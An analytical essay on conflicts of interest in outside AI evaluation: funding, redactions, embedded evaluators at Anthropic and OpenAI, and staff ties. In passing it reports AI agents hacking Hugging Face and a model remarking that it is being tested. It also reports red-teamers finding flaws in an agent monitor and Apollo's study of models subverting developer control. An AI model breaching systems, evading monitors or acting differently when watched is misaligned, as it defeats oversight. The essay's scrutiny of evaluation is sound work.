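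The takeover talks are known from press reports. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A companion piece, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes the talks more loosely as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

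Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and leaves open whether Anthropic still holds its stake. If it does, the stake could be anything from a trivial holding to one that brings real influence.

These ties create conflicting incentives. Anthropic would benefit from an embarrassing finding about OpenAI because the two are rivals, but as a Goodfire shareholder it would also benefit if Goodfire pleased OpenAI and won more business. Goodfire's owners and staff have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that may have been willing to pay over $5 billion for theirs, although turning down that much, if Goodfire did, suggests that they are not desperate to sell. These interests can't be assumed to cancel out, because one might matter a lot and the others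 hardly at all, and an outsider cannot tell which.

The purpose of the work makes some of this less worrying. According to OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. They want to know what is wrong with their models, so flattering results would be of little use to them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A company that hires a specialist to find its bugs has no serious conflict of interest, but one arises if OpenAI later presents the results to the public as an independent assessment.

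| Evaluator | Known ties to developers' money | What an unwelcome finding could cost |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No funding from developers or their employees, but significant free tokens | The tokens, and future access |
| Transluce | 38% of 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | Further gifts from those employees |
| Epoch AI | Paid work for xAI (2025) and Anthropic (2024) | Further contracts |
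| Goodfire | Anthropic's 2025 investment, and OpenAI's reported interest in buying it | Business from OpenAI, or a future sale |

### Credit ratings and the power to choose a judge

Credit ratings are the standard cautionary example of evaluators being paid by those they evaluate. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for these grades by buying the agencies' manuals. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they graded.

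Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer could influence its credit rating without bribing anyone. A bank selling mortgage-backed securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay the full fee only to those whose ratings it used. An agency that was too strict lost the business to a competitor. A few large banks brought in many of the deals, so an agency that offended one of them risked losing far more than one fee. The securities were also new and complicated, which gave analysts a lot of room to choose assumptions that produced the rating the bank wanted.

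Shopping for a rating inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make unbiased estimates of a bond's quality, with independent errors that follow the same bell curve. If the issuer always publishes the highest estimate, the published grade will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of those errors. Reporting only the best of several test runs inflates a score in the same way.

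In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure alone does not prove that fees caused the failure, since many people with no stake in the ratings also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Better evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not charge corporate bond issuers until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

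AI evaluation has some of the same weaknesses. There are few developers, they return to evaluators with every new model, and the methods leave testers a lot of discretion. A developer can also choose which evaluators to invite. If it picks those who have been lenient in the past, the published evaluations will be more favorable than the average evaluator's opinion, even if no evaluator softens its findings to please the developer.

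The comparison with bond ratings is weaker when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. METR and Transluce would lose no fee if OpenAI stopped inviting them, though they would lose access that their research depends on. Their reports also contain arguments and evidence that readers can examine, whereas a bond rating is only a few letters, which many investors accepted without further thought. The closest match would be a system in which the law requires an audit, the developer picks the auditor, and buyers or insurers check only whether the developer passed. The Illinois requirement could lead to such a system if customers start treating the audit as a seal of approval.

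### Industry money in drug studies

Medicine has the most systematic evidence on whether a funder's interest is reflected in results. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It gathered 75 papers rather than examining drug trials directly. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors, and the review combined their findings where possible.

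| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than studies with other sponsors. If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the drug, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The ratio of 0.83 means that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their results less often.

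The review could not attribute the difference to poor methods. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the drug. A company can run a careful trial and still bias the result in its favor, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. Part of the difference may also be innocent, if companies tend to fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

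The main lesson for AI is that a technically sound evaluation can still favour whoever paid for it. The figure on conclusions is a reason to read an evaluator's results as well as its summary, especially when the developer helped edit the summary.

The 27% figure from drug trials can't yet be applied to developer-funded AI evaluations. Drug companies nearly always want the drug to work, while AI developers want high scores on some tests and low scores on others. Many industry-sponsored trials are also run by the manufacturer, which makes them more like a developer's own tests than like METR's. The review's results on harms, the part closest to AI safety testing, were inconclusive. They came from only four papers and were consistent with anything from a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many. Measuring the effect in AI would require comparing many paid and unpaid evaluations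 of similar models, and the ICML map includes only about 166 outside evaluations, which may be too few.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on people who own part of those companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Charities that support the evaluators get money from billionaires who also invest in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if inspectors of BP and Shell got their money from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving".

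METR's list of supporters, for example, includes funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Another METR supporter is Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in the same round. If both men have kept their shares, some of METR's donors make money when Anthropic does well.

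A donor's stake in a developer can be much larger than their donation to an evaluator. Suppose someone owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost that donor $10 million, twice the annual gift. Few reports would have such an effect, but the possibility would give a purely selfish donor a reason to care what the evaluator publishes.

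Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This removes most of the personal profit. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises, so the people who run it still have an interest in the company's success, and so does any evaluator that hopes for a grant from it. Selling the shares and investing the money in a broad fund would deal with the problem much better.

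Another reply is that the gifts are unrestricted. A donor who makes an unrestricted gift cannot order a particular test or bury a report, a protection that a commercial contract may lack. But the donor can still decide not to give next year, and the evaluator knows it. Multi-year commitments give more protection, and so does having many donors, if the evaluator could manage without any one of them.

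The oil comparison is still too harsh. It suggests a charity set up to protect the industry, whereas many donors to AI evaluators give because they fear what AI could do. If they are biased, it is quite possibly towards alarm. Bak-Coleman also cites the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but its money came from the tobacco company Philip Morris, so it is a precedent for funding by developers, not for donations from investors. METR's record also counts against the idea that its donors have made it lenient. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report and found it plausible that the company had crossed its own warning threshold by the summer.

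Bak-Coleman replies that the question is whether the public can be expected to trust the arrangement, however good the intentions behind it. METR's policy applies a similar test to its own staff, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. A donor's small holding in an index fund would surely not have that effect, but many reasonable people would trust an assessment less if a donor provided a tenth of the evaluator's budget and owned a large part of the company under test. To apply the test, they would need to know how much each major donor gives and what stake the donor holds in the developer. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, lets those stakes go undisclosed.

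## What does a developer control once it lets an outside evaluator in?

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access. The developer decides which models and records the evaluator sees, how long the work lasts, which employees it may question, how much of its report the public can read, and whether to invite it back. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their offices and see far more than before. Most of what an insider learns is confidential, so the developers also had more to control.

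### Why access can bind an unpaid evaluator

The simplest limit a developer can set is time. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. It could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, on only two of those days. An evaluator in that position can say little about problems beyond the ones it found.

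The hope of being invited back affects even an evaluator that cares only about the public. Suppose it expects to carry out ten more assessments at a company, and believes that publishing one harsh paragraph would raise the chance of losing them all by 10 percentage points. Publishing the paragraph would then lose it one future assessment on average. If it thinks an assessment does more good than the paragraph, it will soften the paragraph. The same calculation applies to every report, so it may never publish a harsh paragraph.

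In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR admitted that keeping good relations with companies had affected its choices. In November, according to Bot Mutiny, it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. These admissions are better evidence than a critic's suspicion because METR was describing its own position, and the description was unflattering.

### How evaluators came to work inside the companies

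Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) begins its case for them with the limits of testing a finished model. Such a test comes too late to catch accidents during internal use, and it leaves out the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Models also increasingly recognise tests. When Apollo asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Argon misbehaved less than its predecessors, but Apollo had less confidence in that result because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

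Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging Face break-in still supports it, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, after details of that incident came out, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Sam Altman then pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, as Mowshowitz recounts.

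Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker because, as worded, a company could keep it by letting an outside firm test a finished model remotely for a week.

On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so its commercial interests differ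 a good deal from those of a research nonprofit.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices and could use its internal tools. Anthropic could not veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it could still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is the main weakness of embedding evaluators in a company, because another team cannot rerun an investigation that relied on private files and conversations with staff, as it could a test on a public model.

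A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and held no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority is correct and applies to every arrangement described here, since no law required any of them. Expelling METR after such a public promise would still hurt Anthropic. Narrowing the scope of the next assessment would hurt it less, because few outsiders would notice unless METR told them.

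### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first large product of METR's access was an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before Amodei's public commitment. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, and Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

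METR described the access Anthropic gave it as unprecedented. It included metrics on several stages of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR relied on Anthropic's own figures for much of the evidence.

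METR's main published estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, the value that would mean no acceleration, but it includes values both below and above 2, the value in Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The interval also understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method, and the lowest estimate from METR's alternative methods fell well outside it.

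METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers told METR about "signs of life".

METR could not publish most of its best evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without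 revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

The effect is clearest in METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted, as Mowshowitz notes. METR reported that it had found no obvious obstacle to research accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the report, and its value depends on which obstacles METR considered and why it dismissed them. A reader who suspects that a shortage of chips or good experimental ideas will slow research cannot find out how METR dealt with that possibility.

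Mowshowitz infers that the public argument is only the part METR had permission to make, and that a stronger case lies behind it. METR was more guarded, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second team might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR's word would be a fair substitute if the evidence were clear enough that any competent evaluator would report the same thing. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

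Anthropic also changed the scope midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. This isn't evidence of how the company divides its computing power, but it shows that a developer can stop an evaluator from investigating a question, as well as from publishing an answer. If METR had been unable to report the change, nobody outside the two organizations would have known that the check had been planned.

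### From light edits to a publication veto

Redactions in earlier evaluations were much less important. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it removed some wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report because of OpenAI's review. Lucas Sato of METR listed these cuts in reply to a reader's question and wrote that none of them had affected the conclusions or the tone. Sato thought this kind of review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

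That defence is harder to make for the 2026 assessment. METR's conclusions were about whether AI research was speeding up dangerously, and on November 27 the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic asking about the redactions. A report that legislators are going to rely on needs to meet a higher standard than one written mainly to inform interested readers.

A developer has even more power if it can veto publication. On October 20, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic had the power to block. Anthropic let the review appear, but the terms still matter to readers. If a company commissions ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and blocks two of those four, the public sees eight reviews, two of them unfavourable. The unfavourable share falls from 40% to 25%, even if every published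 review is honest.

A veto over publication can influence a report even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who has worked on a report for months does not want to lose it, and may leave out the passage most likely to cause trouble. A right to redact creates some of the same pressure, but the evaluator can still count on publishing something. Readers can also tell from a black bar or a note that evidence is missing, whereas they see no sign of a report that was blocked.

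The difference is smaller if the redaction right is very broad. Almost everything METR learned at Anthropic was non-public, so a right to cut any non-public information could have reduced the report to a few sentences. That couldn't happen because METR was free to publish its main conclusions and had the right to tell readers when those conclusions rested on hidden evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

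Under OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assessors' access depends on the assignment. They may see unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase of the agreement covers no other runs. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. In an earlier test, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in October. OpenAI says it has patched those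 that affected its production systems. METR has not verified this and would need OpenAI's cooperation to do so.

Apollo's assignment is to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, whether difficult tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

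OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is better than none, but it will be hard to enforce. An embarrassing finding from inside a company will usually rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality as its reason.

Apollo faces a stricter rule on what employees tell it. It cannot publish information based on those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes sense because an engineer may be mistaken, have incomplete information or hold a grudge. But it also lets OpenAI choose which employee accounts Apollo can publish when Apollo has no independent proof. If eight engineers tell Apollo that the monitoring works and two describe serious failures, OpenAI could attest to the eight accounts and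 decline to attest to the other two. Unless Apollo could prove the failures independently, readers would see the eight reassuring accounts and only a note that some attestations were missing.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may say when OpenAI declines to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement. They put some pressure on OpenAI to release harmless information, because readers who see a gap may assume the worst. That pressure is weaker when the company has a good reason for silence. Harmless information can still be a trade secret, so a sensible reader won't assume that every gap hides something damaging.

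Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its six-week pilot, due to start in early December, covers OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it received. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

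Transluce also accepted a restriction that METR and Apollo have not described as part of their own agreements. It will test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it may not publish any results about such models. If it finds a serious fault in one, the public will not learn of it from the report. This is awkward because the strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour can appear in internal models long before release.

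The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee gives Transluce someone to appeal to besides the managers whose work it is checking. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so an outsider who doubts the company still has to trust one of its boards.

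| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may seek to cut | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about the cuts | That Anthropic made them, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
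| A further limit | Anthropic dropped one planned check | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No published results on internal-only models |

Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because it shows outsiders what they are missing.

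OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. Ahmad has a point, because an evaluator with a precise question about one training run may learn more from the right data than from months of office conversation. But an evaluator can only request data it knows about, and a problem would probably appear first in informal messages.

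Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The programme could satisfy the Accord without meeting the pledge, because the Accord asked for much less. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

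### Employees who talk to evaluators

A contract can easily give an evaluator access to documents, but the evaluator's access to people depends partly on whether they feel safe to talk. OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. If someone not on the list approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and seek official statements about things they learn informally. But an employee who wants to report a problem that a manager is hiding will probably not want the company to know about the conversation in advance.

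OpenAI's staff had recent reason to be careful. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before announcing the four agreements, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

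The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts overlap. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator could still tell it something the company had not cleared. The company could sincerely regard that as a breach while the employee regarded it as ordinary safety work. The dispute therefore depends on what the researchers shared and what permission they had, which outsiders cannot check. The firings alone do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for candour.

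The three dismissals may discourage candour anyway. An employee who does not know exactly what the rules allow, and has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over conduct close to the limit, has good reason to tell an evaluator less than is permitted. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators and by protecting those who follow them. Evaluators cannot easily detect the effect, because in an interview a frightened employee can seem much like one who has nothing to report.

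### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real, but they justify different kinds of restriction.

The risk of misuse is the better reason to withhold technical details of a weakness. If an evaluator discovers how to get past a monitoring system and publishes the method immediately, it could help an attacker or end up in a future model's training data. The danger shrinks once the company has fixed the problem, so a delay is often enough. METR's October report on OpenAI's monitoring, for example, covered the system as it stood on and before July 21, three months earlier.

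Anthropic's redactions had little to do with this kind of misuse. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, explained them in a December 4 letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other developers.

Some of the cuts are easy to defend on either commercial or safety grounds. A precise account of what is slowing Anthropic's research would help a competitor decide where to put its effort, and estimates of algorithmic progress might help it choose which methods to copy. These details lose their value as methods change, so Anthropic could agree to release them after a year or two. Concern for safety is a reason not to help rivals, but it also makes the evidence important to the public, because METR was investigating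 whether AI progress is becoming too fast to control.

The critics' main reply is that nobody can verify the result. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In October, Anthropic had said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The November report included the conclusions, but Anthropic withheld much of the best evidence.

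White's letter also refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and the company's reasons for this refusal are weaker. The danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a few people could still read it in confidence. Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the material. It may reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians could keep it secret, but that doubt would not apply to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms as METR. The second evaluator could at least report whether it interpreted the ambiguous evidence as METR did.

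Mowshowitz wishes there were fewer redactions but would accept them if the report could not have been released otherwise. That concern is serious as long as access is voluntary, because a company that faces tougher demands can stop inviting evaluators, and the public would then have neither the evidence nor METR's judgement of it. Mowshowitz therefore also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators demand the full report without METR risking its next invitation.

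## Do friendships, job moves and shared beliefs count as conflicts?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, so readers have to trust the judgement of the people who saw it. One of those people was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Career hopes, marriages and close friendships can be conflicts of interest, as money can. Opinions about AI risk fit the definition less easily, although they can bias an evaluation just as badly.

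### The ties reported in 2026

In the most prominent case, one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to an AI safety specialist who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what its agents did between July 7 and July 13, and the two organisations published 91 pages on August 26 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Three investigators had worked on OpenAI's premises for six days (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

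A METR spokesperson replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. That answers the concern if nobody was discussing the appointment during the investigation. Boards usually approach new members some time before announcing them, and the prospect of a seat can create a conflict. Curi reports no evidence of such discussions during the investigation, but METR's reply covers only the date of joining.

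Several people have moved from developers to evaluators. An Anthropic employee left for METR shortly before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. A third person advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. People who helped check a model before release may be reluctant to find that the check missed something. That risk seems small in this case, since persuasion and mental health are different subjects.

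The evaluator's job talks with Anthropic are a more direct conflict. Bak-Coleman found them in METR's disclosures about the November assessment, where METR also answered "No" to a standard question about whether any evaluator was working for the developer at the same time. That was accurate, because the evaluator was negotiating for a job and did not yet have it. But the talks gave the evaluator a personal reason to avoid annoying Anthropic. METR takes no fee from the company, so the evaluator's possible salary may have been a larger financial interest than any METR had.

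METR has also disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some developers' staff. This is unusually candid, but a reader cannot tell whether these people meet for weekly lunches or share houses, or whether the METR staff with such ties worked on the assessment.

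An early version of METR's website named two advisers. One is the specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The other now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, according to Gyges. METR now assesses two companies where its early advisers hold positions, though this doesn't show that they still influence METR.

### The critics' case

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of the links between AI companies, their investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown research centre, run a charity's AI programme and co-founded a forecasting institute. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy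 and Technology as one of a few exceptions.

The map is good evidence that the field is closely connected, but weaker evidence that anyone has captured it. Suppose a field has 20 organisations and 300 people, each of whom has worked at three of them, chosen at random. Of the 190 possible pairs of organisations, only about two on average would have no one in common. A small field will therefore look densely connected even if nobody planned it. Whether a link matters depends on how recent it is, how close it is, and whether the person had any say over the evaluation.

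However, Bak-Coleman's argument is about public trust and does not depend on anyone having a plan. A person who sells their shares or changes their views resolves their own conflict, but the pattern remains.

Gyges's essay focuses on METR and Anthropic. It responds to Dario Amodei, who promised embedded evaluators, mentioned METR, and cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank supervisor works for the government, whereas METR's staff would be working among their friends, or their boss's friends. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably force METR to withdraw.

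Gyges also traces connections through Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive is the early METR adviser who now works at Anthropic. Coefficient funded the research centre from which METR split off, and several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, led Coefficient's technical AI safety programme before helping to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). Coefficient had also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

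The suspicion about RAND adds little, but the career links matter because they overlap. A METR employee might have a former boss and friends at Anthropic, and a former employer whose donors own part of the company. Each tie could be minor, but together they might make it hard to write a damaging report. Gyges shows that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is poor, but goes too far in calling it a malicious lie, because a poor comparison is not evidence of malice.

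Some White House officials share the critics' distrust, though for partly different reasons. Curi reports that they and some AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. People at METR have also drawn criticism for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, and its donors have funded much of the research on that threat.

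These are two separate charges. Ties to the companies would make METR too lenient, whereas ties to effective altruism would more likely make it too alarmed. An evaluator could have both problems, on different questions. But the officials' position as a whole is hard to defend, because the White House also favours letting the industry police itself, and if having friends at OpenAI makes an evaluator's staff suspect, OpenAI's own employees are more suspect.

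### Why evaluators hire from developers

The usual defence is that few other people could do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that developers' employees were well suited to evaluating models. An article in Fortune (2026) on a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, likewise noted that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. The article expressed hope that independent checking would become a profession of its own, as financial auditing did.

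Former employees who have trained models at a developer may also know which internal measurements the staff trust, which safeguards the staff often bypass, and what a vague answer is likely to mean. An outsider without that experience could spend six days at OpenAI reading the wrong files, even if they were free to investigate as they chose. The University of Waterloo's *Conflict of interest guidelines for applications undergoing merit or ethical review* recognise more generally that people with a perceived conflict can sometimes contribute valuable expertise.

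People with ties to a company may be worth consulting for what they know, but they still have a conflict. An evaluator could ask a former employee to explain how the company's systems work and have someone else decide whether those systems are safe. This is harder for a small organisation. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, and if many of the best qualified have close friends at Anthropic, it might not have enough suitable people left.

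People who have worked for a developer are not necessarily sympathetic to it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years. TIME reported that Barnes wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations and described being one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Former employees may judge a company too harshly if they left on bad terms or trust their old colleagues too much if they left on good terms, and a rule that only counts former employees would treat both the same.

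METR's defenders can also point out that it publicly disputed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. A thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that, so METR's reviews are decent evidence that it is independent in fact.

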